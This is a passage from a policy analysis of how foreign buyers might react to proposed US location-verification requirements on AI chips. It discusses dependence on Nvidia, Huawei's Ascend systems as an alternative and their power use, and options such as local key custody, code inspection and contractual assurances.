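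India has bought Nvidia chips for its subsidised national computing programme and plans to develop its own. It also saw a foreign supplier withdraw in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An American company had applied European law to a customer in India, and Indian officials could easily imagine the same happening to chips that needed a supplier's permission to run.

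European governments have complained most openly about dependence on American technology, and some public bodies are replacing Microsoft's software. CSIS compares the chip bill to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns that the United States could control it through its software. But Europe's supposedly independent AI projects still rely heavily on Nvidia. In August 2025, the month it denied that its chips had backdoors, Nvidia told investors it expected more than $20 billion that year from "sovereign AI", projects that countries run for their own use. That was more than twice the previous year's figure.

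American trade groups predict that compulsory checks would change this. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argues that partner governments could see verification as a way for the United States to look into systems inside their borders, even if Washington received no user data. They might then restrict American chips or require local alternatives. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council warns that Chinese firms would advertise their products as "tracking-free".

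Flynn also calls allies' existing concerns about American technology "unfounded" and notes that some countries were already replacing American software. That weakens the case that tracking would be the main cause of any further loss. One of his strongest objections was to checking what chips compute, and the June 2026 text no longer includes such checks. The trade groups give no estimate of lost sales, and their members would have to pay for the checks that remain.

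Companies that sell verification predict the opposite. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders in a letter that reliable checks would bring higher sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. The three companies acknowledged that they would profit. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, relayed an NBC report on the letter to Chinese readers in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

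Both forecasts could be right about different customers. A Gulf company waiting for an export licence would gain from faster approval, while a European ministry that could already buy chips freely would get a new obligation and little in return. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds may provide the first sales data for testing the forecasts, because neocloud purchases can be compared with those of ministries, universities and other direct buyers, which do not yet face the requirement.

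### Where else could a buyer go?

Distrust affects sales only if customers can buy elsewhere. Almost every leading alternative to Nvidia outside China, including AMD's chips and Google's, comes from an American company that the same law would cover. CSIS suggests that firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by appearing neutral, but none of those countries has a company that sells a comparable chip in large numbers.

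That leaves Huawei. In 2025 it compensated for weaker chips by connecting 384 of them in one system. By the analysis firm SemiAnalysis's figures, this system could perform about 300 million billion calculations a second, compared with 180 million billion for Nvidia's 72-chip system. It used about 559 kilowatts of power, compared with Nvidia's 145:

```
Huawei     559 kW ÷ 300 = 1.86 kW per million billion calculations a second
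Nvidia     145 kW ÷ 180 = 0.81 kW per million billion calculations a second
```

Huawei therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. In a data centre with the computing power of about five and a half of those Nvidia systems, the extra electricity would cost about $0.9 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the Nvidia hardware would have cost roughly $17 million to buy. A government that badly wanted to avoid American chips could afford the extra electricity.

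Supply is a bigger obstacle, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese customers want most of them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, which uses Huawei's chips, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is nevertheless good enough for real services. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in December that these chips handle substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

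Running a finished model is easier than training a leading one, and some Chinese companies still depend on American chips for training. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. If Chinese developers find Huawei's chips an inadequate replacement, buyers in Riyadh or Paris probably will too.

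Foreign buyers of Huawei's chips also face a legal risk. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia may therefore avoid Huawei even if it would prefer a chip without a location check.

For the next few years, most foreign buyers would probably accept a location check because they lack a good alternative. The forecast of lost sales will become more plausible as Huawei's output grows. A data-centre chip lasts for years and a law may last longer, so Congress would be unwise to judge the commercial risk only by Huawei's supply in 2026.

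### What might reassure a buyer

Baker's suggestion about Turkey would be easier to apply to AI chips than to Clipper. A manufacturer could put the chips for each market in a separate group, and a local authority could hold that group's opening key. Unlike Clipper telephones with different family keys, AI chips from different groups could still work together, and only the location servers would need to recognise the groups.

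The United States would also give up less than it would have in the 1990s. Foreign custody of Clipper keys would have denied its intelligence agencies access to conversations. With AI chips, it would lose only the ability to identify a chip without asking the local authority. Each signature would still show which market's group the chip belonged to, so a chip sold for use in Malaysia could not pass as one sold for use in another country. If the local authority refused to name the buyer of a smuggled chip, the United States could withhold licences for later shipments.

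Local custody would not reassure foreign buyers if the Commerce Department kept its own register of every chip, as the Chip Security Act would allow. Local custody could also make buyers feel less secure if they worry more about their own government than about the US government. Those buyers would prefer an authority shared among several countries.

Inspection rights have a discouraging precedent. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where British specialists could examine its equipment and source code, supervised by a board led by GCHQ. In 2019 the board reported serious engineering flaws, which it did not blame on the Chinese state, and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment's security. The specialists had also struggled to confirm that the code they inspected matched the code running in British networks. In 2020, after American sanctions forced Huawei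 to change its chip suppliers, Britain ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A decade of inspection found flaws and helped officials understand the risk, but it did not make Huawei politically acceptable.

A manufacturer could instead promise in its contracts, for example, to tell owners about each opening or to compensate them for a leak. A contract can also require the company to resist an order, but the company would still be subject to its own country's law. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if anyone ordered it to suspend their cloud services. That June a French senator asked one of Microsoft's lawyers whether he could guarantee that the company would never hand French citizens' data to the American authorities without French approval, and he said he could not.

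| What a buyer may fear | Local opening authority | Inspection of chips and code | Contract with the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington identifies its chips in secret | Prevents it, if Washington has no register of its own | Little help | Notice, if the law allows it |
| The chip has a hidden function | No help | Some chance of finding it | Compensation afterwards |
| Washington orders the maker to stop support | No help | No help | A promise to go to court |
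| Washington refuses the next export licence | No help | No help | Perhaps a refund |

The last two fears don't depend on the chip having an identity. The United States can already refuse to license a shipment or order a company to stop serving a customer, and Nayara and Huawei both ran into trouble because a supplier withdrew. A buyer who mainly fears being cut off would gain little from an opening authority in its own capital, and might do better to stockpile chips or buy from more than one country.
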